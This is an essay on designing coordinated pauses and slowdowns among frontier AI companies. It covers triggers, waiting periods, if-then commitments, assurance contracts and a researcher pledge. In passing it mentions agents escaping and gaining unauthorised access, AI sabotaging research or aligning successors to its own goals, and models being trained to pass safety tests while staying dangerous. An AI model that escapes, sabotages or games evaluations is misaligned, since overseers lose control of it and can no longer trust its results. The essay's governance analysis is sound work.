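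*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds two options. The bluntest is a temporary stop to all improvement in frontier capabilities, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. The most flexible is a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company could then advance quickly whenever it had a strong case that doing so was safe. But 1% a month is about 11% a year, and A and B would have to agree on how to measure the risk.

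For a pledge among companies, the choice is probably between a cap on capabilities research and a delay before companies use a new model for research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate the two about equally, with a slight preference for the cap. The cap slows work immediately, while the delay has more effect in the long term. They would ideally combine the two measures, but if one were much more feasible, they would push for that one.

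### Coordinated pausing, step by step

The most detailed plan for a pause that starts with a test result is still that of Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, from 2023. It has five steps:

1. Test. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to make biological weapons.
2. Pause. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and delays any scheduled runs. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and stops publishing related research.
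3. Notify. The developer or a third party tells the other developers, who pause their own work on similar models.
4. Investigate. The developer isolates the model, protects it against theft, finds out why it failed, and adds safeguards. Someone outside the company should probably oversee this.
5. Resume. Work restarts when the model reaches a safety threshold.

Each failed test starts a new pause. The proposal calls for a very high danger threshold because pausing is so intrusive, but it doesn't specify the level. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That shows support for the principle, but most of the difficulty is in deciding which capabilities are dangerous enough.

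"Similar" is just as hard to define. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing architecture, size, training data or computing power, but don't say how close two models must be. If A's model failed a biology test, B could point to a difference in architecture and carry on. Comparing results would be simpler. B's model would count as similar if it came close to failing the same test or if B hadn't submitted it, so B couldn't avoid a pause by refusing to test.

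The plan has four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign a contract with penalties and an independent arbitrator. They could all hire the same auditor, who would test their models, notify the other developers if a model fails, and decide when work resumes. Or a law could require all of this, with a regulator in charge. Alaga and Schuett think there should eventually be a law, but consider the shared auditor the most promising compromise between what would be good and what is feasible. It may also carry less legal risk than a contract among competitors.

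Anthropic's experience with biology tests showed that models now do well on most quick tests for dangerous abilities. Since a high score counts as a failure, failed tests are more common than it was reasonable to expect in 2023. A pledge that relied on quick tests alone might therefore halt work indefinitely. Laboratory trials are slow, so if the pledge relied on them instead, the pause would come one model generation too late. A drafter could use a quick test to start a short pause and a laboratory trial to determine whether to extend it.

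### The 60-to-90-day speed limit

Amodei's November outline for US legislation would impose a waiting period before a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" could help improve future frontier models, whether or not the model was found to have a dangerous capability. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei's explanation for drawing the line this way. AI's role in building AI ranges from mundane jobs, such as writing code to filter data, to models that build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei wants to prevent that extreme without banning the mundane jobs. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to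 The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), so a total ban on AI assistance would cut the company's speed roughly in half.

The wait is meant to act like a "control rod", which slows a nuclear reactor. Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor. The wait also gives people time to test the model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting with 10 days and possibly rising to 90, because some problems are hard to find quickly, such as those that arise when many AI agents work together or a task takes a long time. On this view, the wait should last as long as the tests require.

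In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a much longer wait, in which companies could use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They wanted to delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or align the next model with its own goals.

The main criticism is that waiting 60 to 90 days gains too little time. Häggström makes a generous estimate for the 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted. If there are six more model generations before humans lose control, and nothing progresses during each wait, the gain is 6 × 14 = 84 days. The same calculation gives 360 days for a 60-day wait and 540 for a 90-day one. But research continues during the wait, because the company still has its previous model.

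Suppose A's old model lets it do research three times as fast as unaided humans could, and its new one four times as fast. In 60 days with the old model, A does what would take 45 days with the new one, so the wait sets it back only 15 days. If the new model instead doubled the research speed A had with the old one, the wait would set it back 30 days. The wait therefore slows a company most when its models improve in large jumps, which is also when testing matters most.

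Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's computer model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. His results are not independent evidence, because he used the project's modelling too. All these delays are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September, though he never said that the wait alone had to provide it.

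Even these estimates may be too high. Lifland generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement, but Amodei's wording covers only "significantly greater" capabilities. If that means 10% better than the last model, A could release a series of models that are each 9% better and never wait. annawang closes this gap by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small steps add up. In her version, the wait starts when the company files the model's hash (a short fingerprint of its exact weights) with an auditor. Otherwise A could argue about when training had finished.

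Häggström objects that Amodei would like longer waits but won't adopt them without a guarantee that his competitors will do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Amodei wrote his clause for Congress, but companies A to D could give each other that guarantee now by signing an agreement to wait 60 days.

### If-then commitments

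A well-specified trigger also determines what a company must do before it can resume. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development until they are.

His worked example begins with a "tripwire", the capability that brings the commitment into effect. In this case, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Once a model can do that, the company may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The company must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to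 obtain its weights. A company that can't do both should not deploy or keep the model.

Karnofsky then works backwards from the experiment that would settle whether a model has crossed the tripwire. Researchers would give people with no relevant expertise basic equipment and the model, tell them to make the weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run this experiment, so he describes substitutes. Volunteers could attempt the hardest steps with a harmless pathogen. Researchers could also have a human expert advise volunteers over chat, then check whether a model answers the same questions as well as the expert did. The cheapest test is a set of exam questions. Answering them is strictly easier than helping to make a weapon, so a poor score is reassuring but a good score proves little.

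People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still sign such a commitment. Someone who expects the capability next year will think the commitment will soon matter, while someone who thinks the capability will never arrive will expect the commitment to require little beyond testing.

An if-then commitment alone doesn't make companies slow down together. If A's and B's models both cross the tripwire but only A has the required safeguards, B stops and A carries on at full speed. That suits a company worried about a particular misuse, but not one that thinks the whole field is moving too fast. A joint pledge could keep Karnofsky's trigger but change the response, so that when one company's model crosses the tripwire, they all slow down.

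### Choosing the trigger

| Trigger | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Nobody can dispute that it has arrived | It may come long before the danger or after it |
| Capability test | It responds to the danger itself | Tests make mistakes, and developers can train models to pass them |
| Incident | Real events are hard to dismiss | Some harm has already occurred |
| Vote of the members | It can deal with things nobody foresaw | Companies will vote according to their place in the race |
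| Government finding | Someone outside the race decides | It may be slow or political |

A pledge among competitors needs a trigger that leaves little to interpret. Irving doubts that companies will act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing, and ambiguous evidence about a model's abilities is unlikely to work much better. A date leaves the least to interpret. It also suits anyone who thinks, like Lifland, that companies should start as soon as possible.

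Companies also have to define an incident in advance. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July, a pledge that covered "serious incidents" would have left B, C and D to decide whether the escape was serious enough. They could instead agree to stop when an AI system gains access to another organisation's computers without permission. Even then, a company has a reason to keep an incident quiet if reporting it would mean stopping its own work.

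Suppose companies A, B, C and D vote on a temporary stop that would apply only to the most advanced models. A leads, B is one month behind, and C and D are further back. The stop would let C and D catch up, so they would have a reason to vote for it whether or not there was any danger, and A and B would have a reason to vote against it. A vote among competitors could also cause problems under competition law.

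Amodei wants the government to be able to block training or deployment that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because these risks are so hard to measure, but would still rather leave them to the government than to the companies. Alaga and Schuett worry that a regulator might come under pressure to be lenient with the industry.

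A pledge could combine these triggers and take effect when a model fails a test, when a listed incident occurs, or on 1 July, whichever comes first. The fixed date stops companies from avoiding the restraint forever by skipping tests and hiding incidents.

### False alarms, missed alarms and passing on purpose

Suppose that companies A to D train 20 new models in a year, two of which are dangerous. A test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of harmless ones. On average it will produce 1.8 correct alarms and 1.8 false ones, because there are nine times as many harmless models as dangerous ones. If each alarm stops all four companies for two months and no pauses overlap, they will be paused for more than seven months of the year, half of that time because of false alarms.

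A stricter standard of proof reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous models. If the test wrongly fails 2% of harmless models and catches 60% of dangerous ones, there will be about 0.4 false alarms a year, and 0.8 dangerous models will get through instead of 0.2. Which standard is better depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with two wasted months. After several false alarms, people may also ignore a correct alarm, a problem Alaga and Schuett compare to crying wolf.

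Karnofsky explains how both mistakes arise. A model may appear harmless because the testers didn't prompt it well, fine-tune it or give it the right tools, so he recommends giving skilled researchers enough time and resources to get the best possible performance from it. A model may also appear dangerous because it memorised similar problems during training, so testers can keep their questions off the public web. He also suggests a buffer that makes the safeguards compulsory when a model is *near* the tripwire, which reduces missed alarms but increases false ones.

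Developers also have an incentive to make sure their models pass the tests. Alaga and Schuett warn that a company might train a model to do well on them while leaving it dangerous. They suggest private questions, partly secret methods and long tests that involve people, which are all harder to train for. A joint pause should weaken the incentive a little, because when a company's model fails, its rivals have to pause too, so the company doesn't fall behind them.

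If one company's failed test makes its rivals pause too, companies have a reason to fail on purpose. A leading company might declare its own model dangerous to hold back its competitors, and a company that is behind might do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose transparent testing, so that other researchers can see whether a failure is genuine. This conflicts with keeping the methods secret, but an independent auditor could largely resolve the conflict by seeing everything while the companies see only the results.

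### How a pause ends

A fixed term is the easiest ending to agree on, because everyone knows when the others will restart and nobody has to trust an examiner. But the date may arrive before anyone has solved the problem that led to the pause. Amodei wrote in September that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to "keep up", which suggests a slowdown that ends when certain safeguards work.

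Alaga and Schuett prefer a safety criterion for ending a pause, and would make it stricter than the danger threshold that starts one. One reason to do so is that test scores depend partly on luck. Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model fails if it answers 120 or more correctly. A model that knows the answers to 60% of all such questions will score between about 106 and 134 in 95% of tests. If a score of 119 were enough to end the pause, the developer could retest the model until it scored that low. Requiring a score below 100, or a wider range of tests, would prevent this.

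Someone still has to decide whether the criterion has been met. If each company decides for itself, those whose models passed will probably want to restart before the one whose model failed. An auditor or regulator could decide for all of them, but it might wait too long, since it would be blamed for a disaster and not for lost time.

Whether a pause continues or ends when the auditor hasn't made a decision matters as much as who makes the decision. A pause that lasts until the auditor approves a restart gets longer if testing is slow. If the pause instead ends after six months unless the auditor objects, slow testing can let it expire before the auditor has finished, which gives the developer an incentive not to cooperate. A drafter who chooses the six-month rule could extend the pause by a day for every day a company delays the auditor.

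A company that pauses in the hope that others will follow needs another condition for ending its pause. Irving proposes that it resume training if no one follows. This makes going first less risky, but a rival that knows about the condition may wait for the pause to end.

Some people fear that a pause would never end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long period with little funding or progress. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of stopping for an extremely long time is small, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Her argument is more convincing for a months-long pause among a few companies than for a worldwide ban, but the fear of a permanent halt is another reason to put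 an end date in the pledge.

### The jump when work resumes

Hassabis raised the opposite danger when he objected to the 2023 letter on the grounds that computing power would keep growing during a long moratorium. He imagined that after a ten-year stop, a programmer in a garage would have the computing power of a data centre, and the few leading companies, which at least know each other, would face rivals nobody knew.

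His argument is much weaker for a six-month pause than for a ten-year one. Suppose the computing power a given developer can afford doubles every year. After ten years it is about 1,000 times as large, so a developer with a thousandth of A's computing power today could match what A has now. After six months, the minimum the letter asked for, it is only 1.4 times as large.

Even a short pause can let some progress build up, though. Alaga and Schuett warn of "discontinuous scaling", in which companies confined to small models keep finding better methods, then apply them all at once when they can train large models again. Suppose A pauses its large training runs for a year. Meanwhile its computing power doubles, and better methods double what it can do with each chip. Its first large run after the pause could then be effectively four times the size of its last one before the pause. Society would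 have gained a year, but would have less time to adapt to each new level of ability.

Alaga and Schuett argue that the pause has to slow capabilities research, not just deployment. Capabilities research is hard to separate from safety research because some safety techniques also make models more capable. They suggest limiting the data and computing power available for safety research during a pause, and capping the capability gains that research may produce.

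annawang avoids part of the problem by letting the company continue to train a model during the wait and restricting only its use. If the wait also blocked training, she argues, methods would improve in the meantime and produce the same kind of jump. Companies would also have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

A pledge can also make the restart gradual. If each new training run could be at most 1.5 times as large as the last in effective terms, with tests between runs, A would need four runs to use its stored-up fourfold advantage. The companies would have to remain bound after the pause nominally ended, so the pledge should cover this period from the start.

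wolajacy and Hassabis can't both be entirely right. If a pause drove investors away, there would be less new computing power to cause a jump. If chips kept piling up, there would be no AI winter. Nobody has tried a pause long enough to find out, which is a good argument for beginning with a short one.

### One trigger clause, written twice

A vague version might read:

> If any of us develops a model with dangerous capabilities, we will all pause frontier development until it is safe to continue.

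If A's model alarmed its own researchers, B could reply that the capabilities weren't dangerous, C that it was only fine-tuning, and D that it had already made its models safe. A more precise version could look like this, with numbers that the parties would have to negotiate:

1. On the first Monday of each month, A, B, C and D give the auditor the latest version of every model they have trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, whether or not they have released it.
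2. Within 14 days, the auditor tests each model on 200 unpublished questions about work with pathogens, after a serious effort to get its best performance. If a model answers 120 or more correctly, the auditor notifies all four companies that day. This notice is the trigger.
3. From noon UTC the next day, no company may further train, or use for capabilities research, any model covered by paragraph 1 that scored 100 or more or has not taken the test.
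4. The restraint ends for a model when the auditor certifies that ten specialists with 100 hours each have failed to get dangerous help from it, and that a team of professional hackers has failed to copy its weights in 30 days.
5. The restraint ends for all models after 120 days, unless a laboratory trial has shown by then that the model which set off the alarm substantially helps novices, meaning that at least twice as many complete a harmless practice task with it as without it.

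Suppose the auditor tests the companies' models in March 2027, and on 10 March A's model answers 131 questions correctly. A must stop training it at noon the next day. B's best model scored 104, so B must stop too, even if its architecture is very different from that of A's model. C's scored 85, so C can carry on until the April test. D hasn't submitted its newest model and must stop work on that model until it has. If the laboratory trial finds nothing by noon on 9 July, they can all start again.

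## Writing a promise that takes effect only when enough companies sign

Even with a clause as precise as the one above, a company that signs before its rivals may end up stopping alone. An assurance contract removes that risk because a company that signs is not bound until enough others have signed. If too few sign by the deadline, its signature lapses.

### Why signing first becomes safe

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains the idea with a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A resident who helps build it gets 900 if the others help too, but loses 100 if they don't, because a half-built dike is useless. A resident who stays home while the others build gets 950. So everyone stays home, partly because they fear wasting their effort and partly because they hope others will do the work.

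The mayor can remove the fear by announcing that work will start only if enough people turn up. Nobody can then lose 100, but a resident who stays at home while the others build still gets 950. If work will start only when everyone has agreed to help, a resident who refuses gets 0, because the dike won't be built.

The same device works for companies A and B. With the assurance-game payoffs above, A should stop only if it thinks B is more likely than not to stop. Now suppose each company can sign a contract that takes effect only if both sign, and let *p* be the chance that B signs. If A signs, it gets 3 if B also signs and 1 if B doesn't, or 1 + 2*p* on average. If A refuses, both companies race and A gets 1, so signing is never worse for A, however unlikely it thinks B is to sign.

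This is also true with the prisoner's-dilemma payoffs. A can no longer get 4 by not signing while B stops, since B isn't bound unless A is. All of this assumes that companies keep the contract once it is in force, which depends on verification and penalties.

Signing does have some downsides, such as legal fees and nervous investors. If these lower A's payoff by 0.1, A should sign only if it sees more than a 5% chance that B will. That threshold is much easier to meet than 50%, but pessimism can still keep the contract from taking effect. If A is sure that B won't sign, A won't either, which leaves B with no reason to sign. Tabarrok makes the same point about the walk to the town hall.

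### Two promises that both companies can keep while racing

An assurance contract also has to close the logical gap in the circular promises described earlier, where A and B each say "I will stop if you stop". Both keep their word if both stop, but also if both race, so the promises don't determine which will happen.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes this problem and a worse one. If one player promises to match the other and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome keeps both promises. Similarly, two shops can't both keep a promise to charge $50 less than any competitor.

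Kalai and his colleagues make each promise depend on the other side's promise instead of on what the other side does. They imagine a divorcing couple who each hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and fights everyone else, while a tough one always fights. Every pair of lawyers produces a definite result, and hiring a flexible one is never the worse choice. They prove that two players with a rich enough set of such conditional commitments can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what they could secure alone. Company A's promise should therefore read "I will stop if B has signed this text".

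Tennenholtz had already given such promises an exact meaning in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Two players each submit a computer program that will choose for them, and each program can read the other. The program he proposes cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In the table above, a company that switched to a different program would get at most 1 instead of 3.

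The identity test is fragile because one extra space makes two programs different. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study programs that look for a mathematical proof of what the other will do. A program that cooperates only after proving that the other will cooperate can never be exploited by a defector. But the paper also shows that some designs that look cooperative defect against each other, and some that look uncooperative cooperate, even though each program can read the other's rules in full.

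Companies that each wrote their own conditional promise could get similar surprises. Having them all sign a single text is much safer.

### Finding the largest group that will stop

Each company can still set its own condition within a single text. In *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (2015), Reischmann tests a rule under which each person offers to contribute to a shared project if at least *k* others do. If several outcomes satisfy everyone's conditions, the rule selects the one with the most contributors, whereas promises alone don't specify which outcome to choose.

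Suppose company A will stop if at least 2 others do, B and C each need 3 others, D needs 4, and E never signs. We can find out who stops by starting with all the companies that signed, removing any whose condition fails, and then checking the rest again.

| Round | Companies left | Whose condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | D needs 4 others and has 3 |
| 2 | A, B, C | B and C need 3 others and have 2 |
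| 3 | A | A needs 2 others and has none |
| 4 | None | – |

Four companies are willing to stop, but none does. If D required three others to stop instead of four, A, B, C and D would all stop, because each would have three others with it and none needs more than three.

In general, if *m* is the number of other companies a company needs, the group's size is the largest number *k* for which at least *k* companies have an *m* below *k*. In the first case, only three companies have an *m* below 4 and no other value of *k* works, so no group forms. In the second case, four companies have an *m* below 4, so the group has four members.

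Removing companies in this way always leaves the largest possible group. If the members of a group would all be satisfied with each other, none can be the first of them removed, because until then each still has all the others. The method also works if companies name the rivals they need, as long as an extra member never makes a condition harder to meet. It would not work with a pledge such as "I will stop unless E joins."

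D's original demand amounted to unanimity, which E made impossible. D refused to go ahead without E, and this undid the promises of three companies that had not required E to take part. Reischmann cites earlier experiments in which a unanimity rule seemed to lower contributions.

A company can also ask for too few other signers. If A, B, C and D each needed only 2 others, all four would stop, but D could then withdraw and race while the other three remained bound. If B, C and D each ask for 3 others, nobody can leave without ending the pause. The best number to ask for is therefore the largest that the willing companies can meet, which is 3 here. A company that isn't sure whether E will sign has to guess, so letting companies change their numbers later would help.

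### Paying companies that sign if the pledge fails

Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract removes the outcome in which nobody signs because nobody expects anyone else to. An organiser needs *K* people to accept. If at least *K* do, each pays the organiser *S* and gets a public good worth *V* to them. If fewer than *K* accept, the organiser pays *F* to each person who did.

If the contract needs everyone to accept and *V* is greater than *S*, accepting is the best choice whatever the others do. Someone who accepts gets *V* − *S* if the contract succeeds and *F* if it fails, while someone who refuses gets nothing, because their refusal makes the contract fail.

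Suppose signing costs companies A and B 0.1 each, and an outside fund pays 0.2 to any company that signs a contract that then fails. A gets 2.9 by signing if B signs and 1.1 if B doesn't, compared with 1 for refusing, so A should sign even if it is certain that B won't.

A philanthropist could offer this to real companies. If the pledge needed all of A to E to sign, at most four could collect the bonus, which is paid only if the pledge fails. If signing cost each company $50 million in lost business and legal fees, the philanthropist would need to set aside a little over $200 million, and would keep it if all five signed.

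The bonus can persuade companies that want a pause but doubt that enough others will sign. It can't secure a pause that the companies don't want. Tabarrok shows that if success is worth less to people than its price, the contract attracts exactly one signature too few. If five companies would all rather race, a fund that offered them bonuses could therefore pay four of them and get no pause.

He also considers what happens when nobody knows how much the others value the good. In one example, an organiser sets the terms for a large group for its own profit, and the contract succeeds only half the time. Rival AI companies are likely to face the same uncertainty, since each can only guess how much the others want to slow down.

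### Laboratory tests of threshold promises

Bagnoli and Lipman showed in 1989 that, in theory, selfish people can fund a shared project if the organiser refunds them when the project misses its target. But there is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested whether bonuses help people avoid that outcome.

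In an experiment at Purdue University, 280 students took part in groups of ten. A project needed 300 experimental dollars in contributions within two minutes to succeed. Each student knew how much its success would be worth to them personally, between 20 and 100 experimental dollars, and saw every contribution as it arrived. On average, a project's total value to the group was twice its cost. If a project missed the target, the students got their contributions back, sometimes with a bonus.

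| Bonus if the project failed | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% of contributions made at any time | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% of contributions made in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

The difference in success between the two bonuses could be due to chance, but both did better than no bonus. In August, Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that refund bonuses "work" in the laboratory. They raise the success rate, but by much less than theory predicts. Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, explain that in theory, with a suitable bonus, the project should always succeed and the organiser should never have to pay. In the later experiment, a third of projects failed even under the more successful scheme.

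Without a bonus, projects that started slowly tended to fail. Students seemed to take low early contributions as a sign that others were free-riding, and then gave less often. When the bonus was available for the whole two minutes, many students waited until the last seconds, and some groups narrowly missed the target. Someone collecting signatures from companies should therefore have the most willing ones ready to sign publicly on the first day, and pay any bonus only to those that sign early.

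Reischmann's experiment is closer to the five-company example. He put 195 people, mainly students, into groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, everyone had 10 points to keep or invest. Each investment gave all five members 6 points each, so the investor lost 4 points while the group as a whole gained 20. In some groups, members could choose only whether to invest. In the others, each member stated how many of the rest had to invest before they would, and a computer selected the largest set of investors whose conditions were all met.

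Groups with and without conditions invested at similar rates in the early rounds, but in the second half of the experiment, those with conditions invested 93% of the time, compared with 60% for those without. When each person had a one-in-five chance of getting nothing from the project, and nobody knew which others would get nothing, the corresponding figures for people who did benefit were 81% and 53%.

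In theory, play should settle with all five investing, or with four investing, each demanding that three others do, while the fifth refuses. A, B, C and D matched the second pattern almost exactly once D lowered its demand. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) reports that all the stable outcomes in its experiment fitted this theory.

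The arrangement was less robust when people didn't know what the others stood to gain. Some of them tried to free-ride in the last rounds, and their groups' contributions usually collapsed completely. Companies might also be tempted to free-ride as a pledge nears its end date.

A later version allows partial contributions, so it would suit a slowdown better than a pause. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2019), people offer to give *x* units if total contributions reach *y*. When everyone knew what the others stood to gain, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient, meaning nobody could have done better without someone else doing worse. Company A could likewise offer to cut its capabilities research by 30% if all the companies' cuts add up to at least 100 percentage points.

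Apart from the number of players, these games have little in common with a negotiation among AI companies. The students in Cason and colleagues' experiment earned only $26.25 on average. A computer collected whatever they had promised, so nobody could sign and then cheat. A player who refused to contribute still benefited from the others' contributions but could not put them out of business, whereas a company that races while its rivals stop might. These differences probably made agreement easier in the laboratory.

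Companies do have some advantages over the students. They can talk to each other through lawyers, take months over a decision, and learn who is holding out and why, whereas Reischmann's participants were anonymous and could not talk to each other. The experiments are fairly good evidence that conditions and bonuses help people who would already gain from cooperating, but weak evidence on whether AI companies would sign. Conditions helped only after several rounds of practice, so companies should have several chances to revise their demands before anything binds them.

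### What happens below the threshold

US states have had a threshold agreement for almost two decades. A presidential candidate wins by getting a majority of the 538 electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of its votes to the candidate who wins that state. Members of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact agree to give theirs to the candidate with the most votes nationwide, but only once they together hold at least 270 electoral votes, a majority. Virginia became the latest member in April 2026, bringing the total to 18 states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electoral votes, as Lopez (2026) reports in *Virginia joins a national effort to ensure only popular vote winners become president*.

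Virginia took no risk by joining because, as Zeale notes, the compact's members will keep awarding their electoral votes according to their own results until it reaches 270. For the same reason, their signatures have had no effect on any election so far. Maryland joined first, in 2007, and after 19 years the compact has 82% of the votes it needs.

A pledge that is one signature short would likewise leave every company free to develop AI at full speed. States can wait decades because the compact will be as useful in 2040 as it is now. AI companies can't wait that long, so their contract needs a deadline. If the deadline passes without enough signatures, the willing companies can try again with a lower threshold or a milder slowdown.

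Early progress is also a poor guide to whether the last few parties will sign, because those that like an agreement best usually sign first and the ones still missing are the hardest to persuade. All the states that have joined so far lean Democratic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Spanberger’s Virginia joins the campaign to end the Electoral College* (2026).

The League of Women Voters' *Governor Spanberger Makes Virginia the 19th State to Enact National Popular Vote* lists six especially promising states: Arizona, Michigan, New Hampshire, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Together they have 65 electoral votes, and the compact needs 48 more to take effect. Without Pennsylvania's 19, the other five would fall two votes short. Pennsylvania can therefore block the compact if no state outside the list joins, even though the compact's text gives it no veto. The same could happen with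 a pledge that counted computing power instead of companies, so a drafter should check whether any single company has so much that the pledge couldn't take effect without it.

Once the compact's members hold 270 electoral votes, they decide the election, and the remaining states can't undo the result. A pledge among AI companies is that secure only if no company outside it can catch up before the slowdown ends.

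### A pledge for researchers instead of companies

Employees could make a conditional promise without waiting for their employers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted in May 2026, suggests that individual researchers promise to stop working on more capable models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier company sign the same promise. The values of *K* and *N* are still undecided, and the provisional list of companies includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

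The idea comes partly from biologists who voluntarily stopped work towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. The plan begins with a survey to find out whether any version of the pledge would appeal to employees. If one did, a secure website would collect signatures. It would publish the number from each company under a label such as "Org A", and reveal the names only if the pledge reached its threshold.

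This protects people who sign early the way an assurance contract protects companies. If only 30 people sign, nobody stops work and their names stay secret. If enough sign, all their names become public on the same day, and a company would probably find it harder to punish hundreds of people than one.

The text is also more complete than most of the statements by company leaders. It specifies which companies count, what has to happen before anyone stops, and the minimum length of the stop, though two of the numbers are blank. It includes no way to check that signatories have stopped and no penalty for those who keep working.

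Requiring *N* people at every company again gives each company a veto. If each of the seven had an 80% chance of reaching *N*, independently of the others, the pledge would take effect only 21% of the time. Researchers in China are probably the hardest to recruit, since they might face government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing a job. The proposal includes a question to readers about whether a version without them would be worthwhile. The pledge could also require a share of each company's researchers instead of *N* people, because 100 people might be half of one research staff and a twentieth of another.

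Checking identities is also difficult, because the website has to confirm that each person works where they claim to without alerting the employer. According to the proposal, any way of verifying a work email address probably carries some risk. A lawyer could inspect payslips in person, but the lawyer would then hold a list that hackers might steal or a court might demand. Someone would also have to remove people who change jobs, or the tallies would gradually fill up with former employees.

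Those who walked out against their managers' wishes could be dismissed. Researchers on visas such as the H-1B, which ties a foreign worker to an employer, would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. If *K* were 3, the deadline for someone dismissed on the first day would fall about a month before the stoppage ended. The proposal cites an estimate that about two thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, though some are now citizens or permanent residents. A fund for lost salaries and immigration lawyers might persuade more people to sign. Unlike a refund bonus, it would have to pay out when the pledge succeeded.

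It is also unclear how much a walkout would slow AI development. One commenter suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The proposal's author replied that companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that a walkout might not be able to have a major effect for much longer. AI has since taken over more of the research, so those who stayed could give it some of their absent colleagues' work. A walkout by a tenth of the staff might now matter mainly as a warning to governments and the public.

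The employee petition of July 2026 doesn't show how many people would take part. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one later. Signing a petition to Washington is also far less risky than promising to leave one's work for months. The anonymous survey would be a better test, and it could go ahead even if nobody built the website.

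### An entry clause for companies

Nobody seems to have published a full assurance contract for the AI companies themselves. Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme comes closest, but it mainly covers what developers do after a model fails a test, not how many must sign before it binds any of them. A 2026 forum post, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, suggests that the leading companies coordinate to slow their deployments step by step, but this is an informal idea, not a draft agreement.

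An entry clause could be quite short:

> Each company signs this text and tells the trustee the minimum number of other signatories that must stop with it. On the first working day of each month, the trustee publishes these numbers and finds the largest group in which every company has at least as many others as it asked for. If that group has at least three members, this pledge binds them from noon UTC 14 days later. Until the trustee announces such a group, any company may change its number or withdraw. If there is no such group by 30 June 2027, all signatures lapse.

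With the numbers from the example above, the trustee would announce in January that there was no group. Everyone would see that D's condition could not be met unless E signed, and D would have a month to decide whether it could accept three others instead of four. If D accepted three, the pledge would bind A, B, C and D from the middle of February. The clause sets a deadline for withdrawing because otherwise a company could wait for the announcement and then leave during the 14 days.

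The trustee could repeat the calculation after the pledge takes effect. If E signed in April and required four others, the four existing members would meet its condition, and the group would grow to five.

Departures are harder to deal with. If B left the group of four, C and D would each have two others instead of the three they asked for, so they would be free to leave too. A would then be alone, and the pause would end. Companies could avoid this by setting a lower number for staying than for joining. If C and D needed three others to join but only two to stay, the pause would survive without B. But B could then get ahead while the other three were paused, so the pledge would also have to penalize leaving.

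## Checking that the others have really slowed down

Once a pledge takes effect, companies A, B, C and D each need to know whether the other three are keeping it. Anthropic made this a condition of its own restraint in its June 2026 post.

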